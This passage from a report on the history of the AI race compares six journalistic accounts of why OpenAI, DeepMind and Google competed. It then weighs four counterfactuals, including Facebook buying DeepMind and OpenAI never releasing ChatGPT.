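Six accounts by journalists and historians cover most of this history. This report has already mentioned those by Metz and colleagues, Mallaby, and Kevin Roose. The other three are Parmy Olson's 2024 book on Altman and Hassabis, Karen Hao's 2025 history of OpenAI, and Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman.

| Account | What drove the race | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
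| Metz and colleagues | Ego, fear and money, with distrust splitting one group after another | More than 80 interviews, and documents from the Hinton auction |
| Olson | The need for money, which tied two idealistic founders to Google and Microsoft | Years of reporting on both laboratories |
| Hao | A choice to scale at any cost, which OpenAI's mission helped to justify | About 300 interviews, many with current and former OpenAI staff |
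| Hagey | Altman's ambition, salesmanship and faith in progress | More than 250 interviews, including with Altman |
| Mallaby | The failure of Hassabis's plan for a single careful project | More than 30 hours with Hassabis, and interviews with his rivals |
| Roose | The different motives of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis | Interviews and the recollections of former colleagues |

The disagreement is smaller than it looks in the table. Metz and colleagues come closest to the distrust explanation, but they also write that the people most worried about AI were among the most determined to build it "and enjoy its riches". Olson and Hao both describe idealistic language giving way to corporate power. Olson tends more to see the founders as pushed off course by the need for money, while Hao thinks the idealism helped OpenAI gather power from the start. Hao's view most directly challenges the technical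 explanation, because if scaling was a choice, someone could have chosen differently.

Each account is influenced by its writer's sources or by when it was written. Metz and colleagues published in December 2023, weeks after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman because it did not trust him, when distrust was an easy theme to see. Hao had many sources among people who had left OpenAI, some of them unhappily. Mallaby heard Hassabis's side at greater length than anyone else's, though Ferriss, in *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, says he can draw on more than 100 insiders. Mallaby's sympathy for the single-project plan makes OpenAI's founding look like a disaster. Yet Hidden Forces, a podcast that interviewed him, describes the release of ChatGPT as destroying what was left of the plan, so even on this account part of it had survived the rivalry of 2015.

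All six histories also share a bias, because journalists who interview founders learn a lot about the founders' feelings but little about what Baidu's engineers would have built if OpenAI had never existed. Epoch AI's data have the opposite fault. They include a compute figure for GPT-3 but don't explain why anyone agreed to pay for it. The histories are better evidence about who entered the race and why, while the compute data are better evidence about its pace.

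### Four ways it could have gone differently

The table gives a judgement on what would probably have changed in each of four cases.

| If... | Start of the race | Pace | Number of laboratories | Public justification | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook had bought DeepMind | A second AGI laboratory is still likely, perhaps later | Little change | About the same | Fear of Facebook beside fear of Google | Low |
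| Sutskever had stayed at Google | OpenAI opens, but weaker | Large language models perhaps a year or two later | Possibly fewer | Little change | Moderate |
| Musk had never funded OpenAI | A smaller laboratory, or a later one | Slower until about 2019 | xAI still likely | Less talk of dictatorship | Low to moderate |
| OpenAI had not released ChatGPT | No change | Slower in 2023 | Some newcomers arrive later | AGI reaches everyday politics later | Fairly high |

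Facebook could have bought DeepMind. Zuckerberg offered the founders more money than Google did, so the sale would have needed only a change of mind about their two conditions. Google would still have had Hinton and Sutskever, and Facebook would have had DeepMind and LeCun. That is close to the balance of power that Musk later testified was missing, and Altman would have had less reason to write in 2015 that someone other than Google should develop AI first. If fear of a monopoly was the real motive for OpenAI, it might never have been founded.

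But Musk had no more faith in Zuckerberg than in Page. On a visit to Germany in early 2016, Zuckerberg called fears like Musk's "hysterical" and said machines would always be subservient "unless we really mess something up", according to an email from The New York Times in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Musk had also just failed to get DeepMind himself, and would have been just as disappointed whoever bought it. Brockman wanted to work on AI in any case. A second laboratory therefore still seems more likely than not, though this is the least certain of the four cases because it changes the most and its changes begin earliest.

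If Sutskever had stayed at Google, OpenAI would probably still have opened, because it had money, a name and several other researchers by launch day. But it would have lacked the person who argued for a huge increase in compute in 2017 and who saw the value of the transformer early. Google nearly kept him with $6 million a year, and Hassabis also tried to recruit him and failed, according to Huxiu.

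Other people could have done part of Sutskever's work. The scaling-law paper has ten authors, including Amodei, Kaplan and Alec Radford, but not Sutskever. He had, however, helped make OpenAI a place where they could do that work. At Google he would have had far more hardware but a harder argument to win, since the company already had Meena and did not release it. Without him, OpenAI would probably have moved more slowly. Google might have built a model like GPT-3 first, but it would probably have published a paper and kept the model to itself.

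**Without Musk's money,** OpenAI might have been a small laboratory that could not match Google's salaries. Musk gave about $38 million and complained in 2017 that he was providing 70% of the cash. If both figures cover roughly the same period, everyone else gave about $16 million. Other donors might have given more if Musk had not promised to cover any shortfall. Hoffman, for example, was among OpenAI's first donors and later secretly pledged $1 billion to help DeepMind leave Google, according to Unsupervised Learning, a podcast that interviewed Mallaby. Musk's fame would have been harder to replace, because it helped persuade researchers that the project was serious.

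Metz and colleagues write that Musk's departure left OpenAI needing money quickly, and that Altman then ran into Nadella at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho, a meeting that led to Microsoft's first billion dollars of investment. Altman eventually went to a large company because of the price of compute, and without Musk he might have gone sooner. By 2020 OpenAI might have been in much the same position, with a different history and no lawsuit. The founders would have written less about Hassabis as a future dictator, since it was Musk who kept raising the idea.

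If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, the public would probably still have had access to a capable chatbot within months. By November 2022, Anthropic, DeepMind and Google all had unreleased chatbots. A year earlier, Fortune (2021) had reported that DeepMind's Gopher was more accurate than other very large models on many tasks. Microsoft had started adding OpenAI's technology to Bing by October 2022, according to Metz and colleagues, and announced the result in February 2023. A chatbot inside a rival search engine would have alarmed Google at least as much as ChatGPT did.

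But it might not have reached 100 million people in two months, and the surprise mattered. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This is the clearest change in any of the trends, and it came seven years after OpenAI's founding. Nvidia's new H100 chip accounts for some of it, and GPT-4 would have caused a rush of its own. Without ChatGPT, the rush would probably have started later in 2023 and built up more slowly. Google might have waited longer to merge its two laboratories, and Musk would have had less reason to start xAI that March.
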